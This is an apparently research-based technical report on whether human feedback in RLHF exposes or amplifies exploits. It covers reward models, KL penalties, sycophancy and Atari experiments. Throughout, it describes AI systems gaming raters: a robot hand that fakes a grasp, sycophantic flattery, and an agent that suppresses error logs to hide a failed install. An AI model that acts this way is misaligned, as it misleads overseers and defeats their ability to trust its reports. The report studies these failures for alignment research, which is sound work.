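# Whether human feedback on a model's own outputs exposes exploits or amplifies them

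## How a model is trained on human judgments, and what counts as an exploit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. A person picks the better of two outputs. Developers use many such choices to fit a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer, then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers first used the method at scale on simulated robots and video games, and later on language models. Its main weakness is that a system can learn to win approval for outputs that don't deserve it. There are two opposed views on whether having people keep judging the system's latest outputs exposes this problem or makes it worse.

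An early example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on joint work with DeepMind. Human evaluators judged videos of a simulated robot trying to grasp objects. The robot moved its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators rewarded this. The developers noticed and added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate. OpenAI described the case in a few sentences and an animation and did not report how many judgments were involved, so the evidence is anecdotal.

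The hopeful view is that people who keep judging a model's behaviour will see what it does wrong and mark it down. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's companion post, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the repeated cycle lets a human "spot and correct any undesired behaviours". If feedback stops early, the system enters situations that nobody has judged, where the predicted reward may be far too high. Here, "exposure" means that new judgments reveal bad behaviour and help correct it.

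The robot hand also supports the view that feedback amplifies exploits. The evaluators watched the robot's own behaviour and approved of it. OpenAI conceded that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". Each time the evaluators preferred an apparent grasp to a genuine attempt that missed, they reinforced blocking the camera.

### From two outputs to a score

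In this report, the policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A rater is a person, or a simulated stand-in, whose judgments of outputs are used in training. In the standard sequence for language models, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, train a reward model on comparisons of the fine-tuned model's outputs, and then optimise the policy against the reward model.

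In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed raters two clips, each one to two seconds long. Raters could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them, and they took three to five seconds on average. With language models, the rater reads a prompt and compares two or more answers. Developers ask for comparisons because people are poor at giving consistent absolute scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in early trials (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

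A comparison carries less information than a grade. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reference book on current practice, that the chosen answer is often incorrect, only better than the alternative. So if both answers contain the same trick, the rater's choice between them cannot penalise it.

The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that produces a score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

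$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. When the scores are equal, the formula gives each output a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring output's chance rises to 73% with a one-point lead and 95% with a three-point lead. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen output and $y_r$ the rejected one. As Lambert notes, only differences in score matter, so adding the same constant to every score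 leaves these probabilities unchanged.

This procedure tolerates random mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues built in an assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. But the procedure does not correct errors that raters share. Suppose nine raters in ten prefer the apparent grasp to a real one seen from an awkward angle. The best-fitting reward model will then score the apparent grasp about 2.2 points higher, and more labels of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise.

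### Training against the score

Developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more probable. They rarely maximise the raw score. They subtract a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another):

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$R(x,y)$ is the reward the policy receives in training. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to output $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce an output, the penalty lowers the reward for that output by about $2.3\beta$. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the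 KL divergence. Most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert, and the reference is most often the model after fine-tuning on example answers.

Ziegler and colleagues gave as one purpose of the penalty that it keeps the policy within the range of outputs where the reward model is valid. It does this only loosely. The policy that would maximise the penalised reward is

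$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so a score advantage multiplies the odds of an output exponentially. For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and rescaled the scores so that one point equalled one standard deviation among the starting model's outputs. At the optimum, an output with a one-point advantage over another would gain on it by a factor of $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but the penalty clearly leaves room for a trick that the reference model would almost never have produced. Nor does it distinguish a good departure from a bad one, since it measures only distance.

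### Whose outputs the raters judge

As the policy changes, its outputs become less like those used to train the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more labels on the old outputs do not help. A reward model is simpler than human judgment, so no setting of its parameters matches people on every possible output. Training the reward model selects the setting with the least error on outputs from the starting policy, but a different setting would have the least error on the current policy's outputs. Unlimited labels on the old outputs would identify the first setting exactly but bring it no closer to the second. Training the policy then makes the problem worse, because the policy gains most from outputs that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising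 while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

One solution is to ask raters about the new outputs. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweighted each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy was than the starting policy to produce that pair. This beat standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot data without new labels. But few or none of the old comparisons will include a behaviour that the starting policy hardly ever showed, and reweighting can't add missing judgments, so people still have to judge really new behaviour. The method's error bound also grows with the largest weight.

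How often someone looks is a matter of degree. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, ran the main options side by side:

- With fixed data (also called offline), all the judged outputs come from the starting policy. Developers fit the reward model once and optimise the policy against it.
- With batched collection, developers train the policy against a frozen reward model, have raters judge a batch of the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on everything gathered so far, and repeat. A round in this experiment was 25,600 comparisons.
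- With fully online collection, both models change after every small group of judgments, in this case 64.

The best online method tested needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of training on 200,000 labels from a fixed dataset. But the labels came from a simulated rater, a large reward model trained on real human feedback, and the same model graded the results. The gain is therefore in how quickly a policy learns to get high ratings from its rater, and a policy that got them undeservedly would have scored just as well.

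Batched collection became common in large part because people are slower than simulations. Ziegler and colleagues ran a system close to fully online, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. A bug in any one part broke the whole process, and they often identified a careless rater only after some of that rater's labels had been used in training. They recommended batches for future work, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) switched to batches in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

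The terminology is inconsistent. Stiennon and colleagues called their alternating batches "offline". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls much the same arrangement "online", though it notes that this usage is unconventional. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) instead uses "iterative RLHF", to distinguish large batches from an update after every pair. Here, "batched collection" covers all of these. "On-policy feedback" means judgments of outputs from the current policy or one very close to it. Developers use that term loosely too. Lambert writes that in preference data it tends to mean only that the outputs came from the current family of models.

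Production models usually go through this cycle more than once. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive RLHF versions of a chat model and over a million comparisons. Meta collected new comparisons on the latest version's outputs to keep the reward model accurate for that version. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and teams expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Developers have not made public how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much comes from other AI models.

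*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that each time the developers of conversational models in production added a new batch of judgments, the reward model became more accurate on that batch, while its accuracy on older batches held steady or rose slightly. This would be expected if the policy keeps producing outputs unlike those its reward model was trained on. Accuracy here means agreement with the raters, so the result does not show whether the raters were right.

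Fresh judgments also cover only what the policy happens to produce, and RLHF tends to narrow its range of outputs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a concern that this would make the data less varied, and reports putting several snapshots of the model in front of raters at once to keep some variety.

### Two gaps, two kinds of exploit

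It helps to separate three quantities, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, do. Write $q$ for the true quality of an output, $h$ for the approval that raters give it, and $r$ for the reward model's score, all measured on one scale and against the same baseline output. The distance between what developers want and what training rewards then splits in two:

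$$q - r = (q - h) + (h - r)$$

The first bracket is the raters' error, and the second is the reward model's error in predicting the raters' judgments. The table gives invented values.

| Output | $q$ | $h$ | $r$ | $q-h$ | $h-r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real grasp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aimless motion that the reward model overrates | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hand placed between camera and object | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

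A reward-model exploit is behaviour that the reward model scores highly but raters would reject if they saw it. Lambert gives the example of a language model that repeats rare words because a quirk of the reward model's training makes them score well. A rater exploit is behaviour that raters approve of even though it is worse by the standard they are meant to apply. Flattery and sheer length can both work this way.

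Common definitions of reward hacking cover exploits of the reward model but not of the human raters. *Llama 2* describes it as getting high scores from the reward model but low scores from human evaluation, which would exclude the robot hand because people also rated it highly. Wen and colleagues consider exploits of raters more harmful, because people can refuse a bad output if they recognise it. They also expect these exploits to be harder to learn, since the policy trains on the reward model's score and never observes the raters' approval directly. But the reward model learned from those raters and inherits their weaknesses, so a persuasive argument for a wrong answer may score highly with both.

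Labels on new outputs are measurements of $h$, so they can pull $r$ towards $h$ and shrink the second bracket, but they contain no information about $q$ beyond what raters can perceive. That is enough to correct a reward-model exploit. With a rater exploit, a better reward model reproduces the raters' mistake more accurately, and the harm depends on how often raters see through the behaviour. Many real cases mix the two. If raters slightly favour long answers and the reward model exaggerates that preference, fresh labels should remove the exaggeration but not the preference itself.

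To show that a model has exploited its raters, researchers need a standard of quality from outside the rating process. Wen and colleagues use tasks with known answers. They say the standard usually has to come from experts working without time limits, who are too expensive for large-scale training. Stiennon and colleagues treated their own judgment of a summary as correct and hired raters to approximate it.

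### Corrections from outside the labelling loop

An observer saw that the raters' labels were wrong and added the white lines to the robot's scene to change what the raters saw. A fix like this is a developer correction, as distinct from a rater's label, and it can be made to the instructions, the interface, the data or the reward.

In their work on summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues found that raters strongly favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source. The model was doing very well according to the labels, but the researchers concluded that the raters had been judging something other than the quality they had in mind. For the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often raters agreed with researchers. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed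 with each other 73% of the time.

A developer's correction is easily mistaken for an effect of the raters' feedback, because people supply both. The raters' labels corrected an exploit if it would have faded without the developer's change, as raters kept judging new outputs under the same instructions and with the same view of the behaviour. In the robot's case, both probably contributed in sequence. The lines let evaluators see the gap between hand and object, and their ordinary comparisons could then penalise it. OpenAI reported no run that continued without the lines, so nobody can say whether the evaluators would eventually have noticed the gap without them.

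## What theory predicts about fresh judgments

A few simple calculations show when raters' labels can remove an exploit without a developer's help and when they make it more common. The argument that feedback exposes exploits is about which behaviours appear in the judged outputs, while the argument that it amplifies them is about whether raters who see the behaviour mark it down or prefer it.

### Coverage: whether raters see the exploit

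Suppose an exploit appears in 1 of every 100,000 outputs of the starting model. If raters judge 10,000 outputs, there is about a 90% chance that none of them contains it. The reward model then scores the exploit by extrapolating from other outputs, and the score may be badly wrong. With a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.1, an overestimate of just over one point is enough for optimal training to raise the exploit's share to about 30%.

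Raters now judge 10,000 outputs of the new policy, and about 3,000 of them contain the exploit. If developers pair the outputs at random, about 2,100 of the 5,000 pairs will have one output with the exploit and one without. Raters who dislike the exploit will reject it in most of those pairs, and the retrained reward model will score it low. Developers would need about 300 million outputs of the starting model to collect as many examples, because the exploit was rare before optimisation spread it.

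In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their coverage number is large when the judged outputs rarely vary in the ways that matter for the policy developers are aiming for. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the distance between that policy and the one that produced the outputs. If all comparisons come from the starting model's outputs, the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ can grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the coverage number. If each batch comes from the latest policy, it grows only as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times the coverage number, because every round makes the next batch more informative. To make the error ten times smaller,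 a developer may need a hundred times as many comparisons when using only old outputs, but only some additional batches when collecting on-policy.

These theorems assume that the feedback follows the true preferences exactly, so they don't apply to exploits of raters' errors. They also show that fresh outputs are only one way to get coverage. Kim and colleagues constructed a sampling scheme, computed before training starts, that reaches the target in two rounds whatever the starting model's coverage. But the scheme requires a list, made in advance, of the features on which outputs can differ, and that list may not include an exploit nobody has thought of.

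Fresh outputs are also different from fresh judgments. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that the usual KL penalty is an average over the current policy's outputs, so computing it requires new samples. Basic DPO uses only old samples. New samples help keep the policy near the reference model even if no person reads them, but they can't show whether raters would like a new behaviour.

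Paul Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* gives the exposure argument in its most general form. If no single decision can do much harm, developers need not worry that future inputs will differ from past ones. The system may behave badly for a while after a change, but developers keep retraining it on new data, so the total harm stays small. Christiano compares this to a regret bound, a mathematical guarantee that a learner's total losses will not greatly exceed those of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Such guarantees exist for simple classes of model, but Christiano says little of interest can usually be proved for neural networks. The guarantees also measure losses using the labels the learner receives, so if those labels are wrong, the system adapts to the wrong labels.

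With batched collection, developers also train the policy once more after the last retraining of the reward model, so raters have not judged any exploits that emerge in this final stage. If the product is low-stakes, developers can correct them in the next version.

### The verdict: whether raters prefer the exploit

Let $p$ be the probability that a rater prefers an answer containing the exploit to an honest one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices accurately gives the exploit a score advantage of

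$$r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{honest}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Optimal training with KL weight $\beta$ turns this advantage into a multiplier on the exploit's odds. If $s_0$ is the exploit's share of outputs before training and $s_1$ its share afterwards, then

$$\frac{s_1}{1-s_1} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The exploit becomes rarer if $p$ is below one half and more common if $p$ is above it. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting share of 1%. In the last column, the second round starts from the first round's policy and uses that policy as the reference for the KL penalty.

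| Raters prefer the exploit ($p$) | Score advantage | Odds multiplied by | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 0.017 | 0.02% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 7% | 36% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 37% | 97% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 4,784 | 98% | almost 100% |

A modest preference among raters therefore becomes a very strong tendency in the policy. At $p = 0.6$, raters still choose the honest answer in two of five comparisons, yet after two rounds the policy hardly ever gives one. Near the threshold, a small change in raters' preferences reverses the result. If raters choose the exploit 48% of the time, its share falls by more than half in one round, but if they choose it 52% of the time, its share more than doubles.

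The growth from 37% to 97% depends on which model developers measure the KL penalty against. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) note in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that practical algorithms can apply the penalty relative to the previous round's policy. Two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are then equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.05$, so the effective penalty gets weaker with every round. If developers instead retrain from the original model each round, the share is 37% after the first round and still 37% after the tenth. Kim and colleagues keep the original model as the reference throughout, and the effect does not compound in their analysis. Researchers have tested resets of this kind with simulated raters.

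A fixed dataset with enough examples of the exploit would produce the same score advantage and the same 37%, so the raters' preference is enough to cause amplification without any new judgments. New judgments give raters a chance to reject bad behaviour, but they make amplification worse if raters like the exploit and it was too rare in the old data for the reward model to learn that. Suppose an exploit starts at 1 in 100,000 and the reward model happens to score it, correctly, as equal to an honest answer. Nothing changes until some other pressure makes the exploit common enough to appear in a batch. Raters then prefer it, the retrained reward model gives it an advantage for the first time, and the next round of training makes it more common.

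This model is only illustrative, and the direction of the change it predicts is more trustworthy than the percentages. It assumes two kinds of answer, a fixed $p$, a reward model that fits perfectly and training that reaches the optimum. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same mathematics to trace how a systematic shift in raters' judgments passes through the reward model into the policy. It cautions that the actual change depends on the model's capacity, the optimisation procedure and how reward varies across possible responses, so researchers have to measure it.

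### A condition for growing sycophancy

Real exploits come in many versions, and raters like some versions more than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens in that case. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For a given prompt, some of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief and the others correct it. In the notation used here, optimal training makes agreement more common exactly when

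$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]$$

where each side is an average over the starting model's answers of that type. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, especially when $\beta$ is small. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another, the condition reduces to $p > 1/2$.

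When training is gentle (large $\beta$), the condition becomes a comparison of average scores. Shapira and colleagues showed that if the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, agreement has the higher average score exactly when the average of $\ln(p/(1-p))$ is above zero. Here $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, and the average is over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. A few emphatic rejections of agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it, so agreement can win more often and still have the lower average score.

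A made-up example shows that the strength of training can determine whether agreement becomes rarer or more common. Suppose that 85% of the agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 15% are grovelling and win only 1% of the time. Raters pick the agreeing answer in 51% of all such pairs, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.34, so very gentle training makes agreement rarer. Stronger training, with $\beta$ below about 3, makes it more common. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 49, and a starting share of 1% becomes about 33%. The grovelling answers have nearly vanished by then, and almost all of the agreement is tactful flattery that raters couldn't see through.

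The condition also depends on how uncertain the starting model is. If the model almost always corrects a particular false belief, training has few answers that agree with the belief to promote, and their share changes little unless their reward advantage is very large.

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models meet the condition. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong opinion, and generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and rarer on the rest. This supports the formula for a fixed reward model. The researchers collected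 no new human labels, so the experiment does not test whether raters would have corrected the reward models. They also instructed the answering model to agree or disagree, so the 30–40% is a poor estimate of how often the problem arises naturally.

### Which exploits survive

Training might, for example, bring out twenty exploits, all of which the reward model overrates. Raters would reject fifteen and prefer the other five. Over several rounds of fresh labels, the fifteen would become rare and the five would spread. The remaining exploits would be the ones that raters are worst at recognising. Someone who counted exploits would still report great progress, and so would someone who tracked approval, because raters like those five.

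Fresh judgments can therefore expose crude tricks and amplify convincing ones in the same training run. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. As part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking, they write that policies and evaluators adapt to each other, and that this often stabilises shared blind spots instead of removing them. The calculation above supports this for blind spots that the raters share, but not for errors that only the reward model makes.

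Even those errors may persist if the reward model is too simple to express the correction. Gauthier and colleagues analysed the loop in which a policy's outputs are later used to retrain its reward model. They treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first, and the retrained reward model is the response. A policy that anticipated this response would discount any output that the reward model currently overrates. Standard training optimizes the current score and ignores the response.

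In their analysis, the policy moves into a region where the reward model is wrong, and retraining on outputs from that region can reinforce the error. They call this alignment collapse. The judgments are accurate in this theory, so the fault is in how the reward model generalises from them. In their tests with small neural networks, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model could not represent the true standard of quality. They also proposed a penalty on outputs that would distort the next reward model, and report that it gave better results than standard repeated training with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Fresh labels can therefore remove reward-model exploits only if the reward model is able to learn the difference that the raters are pointing out.

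### When both answers contain the exploit

Shapira and colleagues call a pair of answers mixed if only one has the behaviour in question, and show that only mixed pairs can create a gap in score between agreeing and correcting answers. If both answers come from the same policy and a share $s$ of its outputs contain the exploit, the fraction of mixed pairs is $2s(1-s)$. This fraction is 2% when $s$ is 1%, peaks at 50% when $s$ is 50%, and falls to 6% when $s$ is 97%.

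Fresh labels are therefore most informative while an exploit is spreading. If nearly all outputs use it by the time the next batch is collected, both answers in most pairs will contain it. Raters will then choose between them on other grounds, and the data will hardly show their view of the exploit, even if they strongly dislike it. A reward model trained only on that batch could lose whatever it had learned about the exploit. The same can happen after raters' feedback has suppressed an exploit, because new batches then contain too few examples to teach the reward model that raters disliked it.

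This is a reason to keep old comparisons and train on everything collected so far. Developers can also deliberately create more pairs in which only one answer uses the exploit. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyses a scheme that draws one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference model. If the exploit's share is 97% in the current policy and 1% in the reference model, about 96% of pairs will be of this kind. The scheme doesn't change which answer raters prefer, however, so raters who prefer the exploit will express that preference far more often.

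A bias can also seem to have been corrected when fewer pairs of answers differ in it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports an experiment with five rounds of RLHF, each of which added new comparisons to the old ones. The bias it studied went together with higher-quality answers, so comparisons tended to reward it. The bias spread rapidly in the first three rounds, but its growth slowed in the fourth and was mostly suppressed in the fifth. The paper attributes this to a fall in the number of pairs where only the preferred answer had the bias, which left the reward model with less evidence in the bias's favour. Answer quality also improved more slowly. On this account, the spread of the bias slowed without raters having learned to recognise it.

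### When raters see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the case in which the reward model predicts approval perfectly. They assume unlimited comparisons, so the only remaining error is the raters' own, which arises solely because raters do not see everything the system did. Raters see an observation, such as a log file or a camera view, form a belief about what produced it, and compare options by how good they expect each one to be. Standard RLHF then selects the policy that looks best to the raters.

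Two quantities describe how the raters go wrong. For each course of events, the overestimation error is the amount by which raters value it too highly, or zero if they don't. The underestimation error is the corresponding amount in the other direction. Write $E^+$ and $E^-$ for their averages over everything that a policy does, $Q$ for the policy's true average value and $H$ for its value as it appears to raters. Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

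- Deceptive inflation is an increase in both $E^+$ and $H$. The policy looks better, and raters overestimate it more.
- Overjustification is a decrease in both $E^-$ and $Q$. Raters underestimate the policy less, but it has given up real value to achieve this.

Their central theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observation. It compares a policy that raters judge to be best with one that is truly best. If neither policy is best by both standards, the one raters prefer must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

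The proof is short. For any policy, the gap between appearance and truth is

$$H - Q = E^+ - E^-$$

$H$ is higher and $Q$ is lower under the raters' favourite policy than under the truly best one, so the gap $H - Q$ is larger. This requires a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both. Deceptive inflation is a rise in both $E^+$ and $H$, while overjustification is a fall in both $E^-$ and $Q$. This definition of deception does not require the system to intend to deceive.

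In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips, which is worth 10 points if it works and −5 if it fails. It can also add a command that suppresses error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts another $r$ points, because the user dislikes it.

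When the log shows the drivers and nothing else, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure, for a total of $-4-r$. Let $b$ be the rater's suspicion, the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth $1 - b(5+r)$, while an openly reported failure is worth −4. Hiding looks better whenever

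$$b < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 5$, the threshold is 50%. A rater who sees a 40% chance that a silent log hides a failure values the silent log at −3 and the honest error message at −4. The rater therefore prefers the hidden failure, even though its true value is −9. This is deceptive inflation, with the same structure as the robot hand in front of the camera. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in this small environment with a simulated rater, the agents switched between hiding and honest logging exactly where the formula predicted.

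Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. If CUDA has only a 20% chance of installing correctly, the agent should stop after the drivers, for 1 point, since an open attempt is worth −1 on average. But to a rater with 60% suspicion, stopping quietly looks like −5, because the silent log might conceal a failure. RLHF will then choose the open attempt. This is overjustification: the agent takes a bad gamble to avoid appearing to hide something. In another of the paper's examples, the agent prints a long log that the user doesn't want, just to prove that an installation succeeded.

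Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not calculate expected values over every possible course of events. They regard the assumption that people do as optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The theorem does not show how often these failures occur, because it describes the policy that RLHF would select at the optimum, and a real training run may never produce the exploit.

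### How the raters' verdict can change

The amplification argument assumes that raters' preferences are fixed, but critics can reply that raters learn. Suppose raters prefer an exploit 60% of the time in the first round, then recognize it and prefer it only 40% of the time in the second. In the earlier example, the exploit's share would rise from 1% to 37% after the first round and return to 1% after the second. Restarting from the original model with the new labels would reduce the share to 0.02%.

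Lang and colleagues support this reply formally by showing that if raters knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its environment, a policy's apparent value would on average equal its true value. In the software example, a rater who knew that the agent always hid its failures would read every silent log correctly. Suspicion would rise to 100%, and the agent would lose by hiding errors. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic, but raters may partly meet them if they see many outputs of the same policy and later learn what happened, for instance when a user discovers that CUDA is missing. Seeing more logs is not enough, because a hidden failure looks the same every time. If a developer tells the raters about the trick, the resulting improvement is a developer correction, even though it comes through the raters' labels.

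Raters also disagree with one another, and in the simple model $p$ is the average over all of them. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the exploit 60% of the time, while the other 30% are experts who prefer it only 5% of the time. The average is 43.5%, which is below the threshold, so the expert minority is enough to make the exploit rarer. If the majority preferred it 80% of the time, the average would be 57.5%, and the experts could only slow the exploit's spread.

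The way developers combine the labels also matters, because majority voting reduces random mistakes but strengthens a bias that raters share. If every rater has a 60% chance of preferring the exploit and developers record the majority verdict of three, the exploit wins 65% of the recorded comparisons. Its share after one round is then 82% instead of 37%.

Changing who rates the answers could also help. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and that this would be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They conjecture, but did not test, that independent raters would produce less sycophantic models because they are less likely to share the prompt writer's misconceptions. Using independent raters would not stop raters from choosing an agreeable answer because it seems kinder to the user.

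Developers can address the cause more directly by giving raters better information: they can show them the full record, give them more time, or provide tools and AI assistance for checking an answer. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap judgments of partial observations with a few expensive judgments of everything that happened. They also tried leaving the raters' view unchanged and correcting for it in the reward model, using a known description of what raters see and believe. In three of four small test cases, this led to the truly best policy where standard RLHF had not. The correction requires an accurate model of the raters' beliefs, and sometimes even that is insufficient. For example, when CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent was set to suppress errors, so comparing logs can't reveal how the rater values those two cases separately.

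Finally, developers can penalise a known exploit themselves. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest reward penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the two-answer model, this penalty is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which cancels the advantage that raters gave the exploit. The method depends on a detector that reliably recognises agreement, and the researchers warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. A policy penalised for one habit may also adopt another that raters like just as much. Someone also has to identify the exploit before building a detector for it, and the raters' comparisons will not reveal it if the raters prefer it.

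## Experiments in which the simulated rater makes no mistakes

The simplest way to test the exposure argument is to replace the rater with a program that always judges correctly. In a video game, the program can read the score. With language models, researchers treat a large reward model's judgments as correct and train a smaller reward model to predict them. A scoring rule that researchers treat as the truth is called a gold reward. The raters' error, $q-h$, is then zero by definition. If the policy gets worse while its learned reward rises, the learned reward model must be wrong, and researchers can check whether training it on judgments of newer outputs corrects it.

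### Labels collected only at the start

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with a simulated rater that preferred whichever clip earned more reward in the underlying task and declared a tie when neither clip earned any. They did this on simulated robotics tasks, with 700 labels and five runs per task, and on Atari games, with 5,500 labels and three runs per game.

In a normal run, a quarter of the robotics labels and 500 of the Atari labels came from clips of the untrained agent. The rest came during training, at a gradually falling rate. In the version without online queries, all the labels came at the beginning (5,000 instead of 5,500 in Atari), and the agent then trained against a reward model that got no new ones.

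The agents trained with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, keeping up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's situations change as it learns, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. This fits the Pong result well, because an untrained player concedes many points and rarely wins one, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that conceding is bad but little that scoring is good. A reward model trained on those clips would therefore rate an endless volley nearly as highly as any other behaviour.

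If the rater labeled new clips, it would compare some clips of endless volleys with clips in which the agent scores, and would prefer the scoring, so no developer would have to notice the problem. But the agent would have to score occasionally, because comparing two clips of volleys produces only a tie.

In both versions the agent kept playing and learned from its latest games. The main difference was when the rater judged the agent's play, so the experiment comes close to isolating the value of new judgments. However, in the version with fixed labels, the rater had judged an agent that could not play at all. A language model fine-tuned on good examples already writes passable answers before anyone compares them, so early labels should be more useful for such a model than they were in Pong.

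### A good reward model, frozen

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested fixed labels under much more favorable conditions. They trained agents on nine Atari games, starting from recordings of an expert player and then using comparisons of short clips. A full run used 6,800 labels, with 500 provided at the start and the rest added over 500 rounds, an average of about 13 new comparisons per round. In most experiments the labels came from a program that read the game's score.

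The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although this reward model had already learned from a full run's worth of labels, including labels on skilled play, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues plotted one run for each of these three games, and in those runs the predicted reward kept rising while the game score plummeted.

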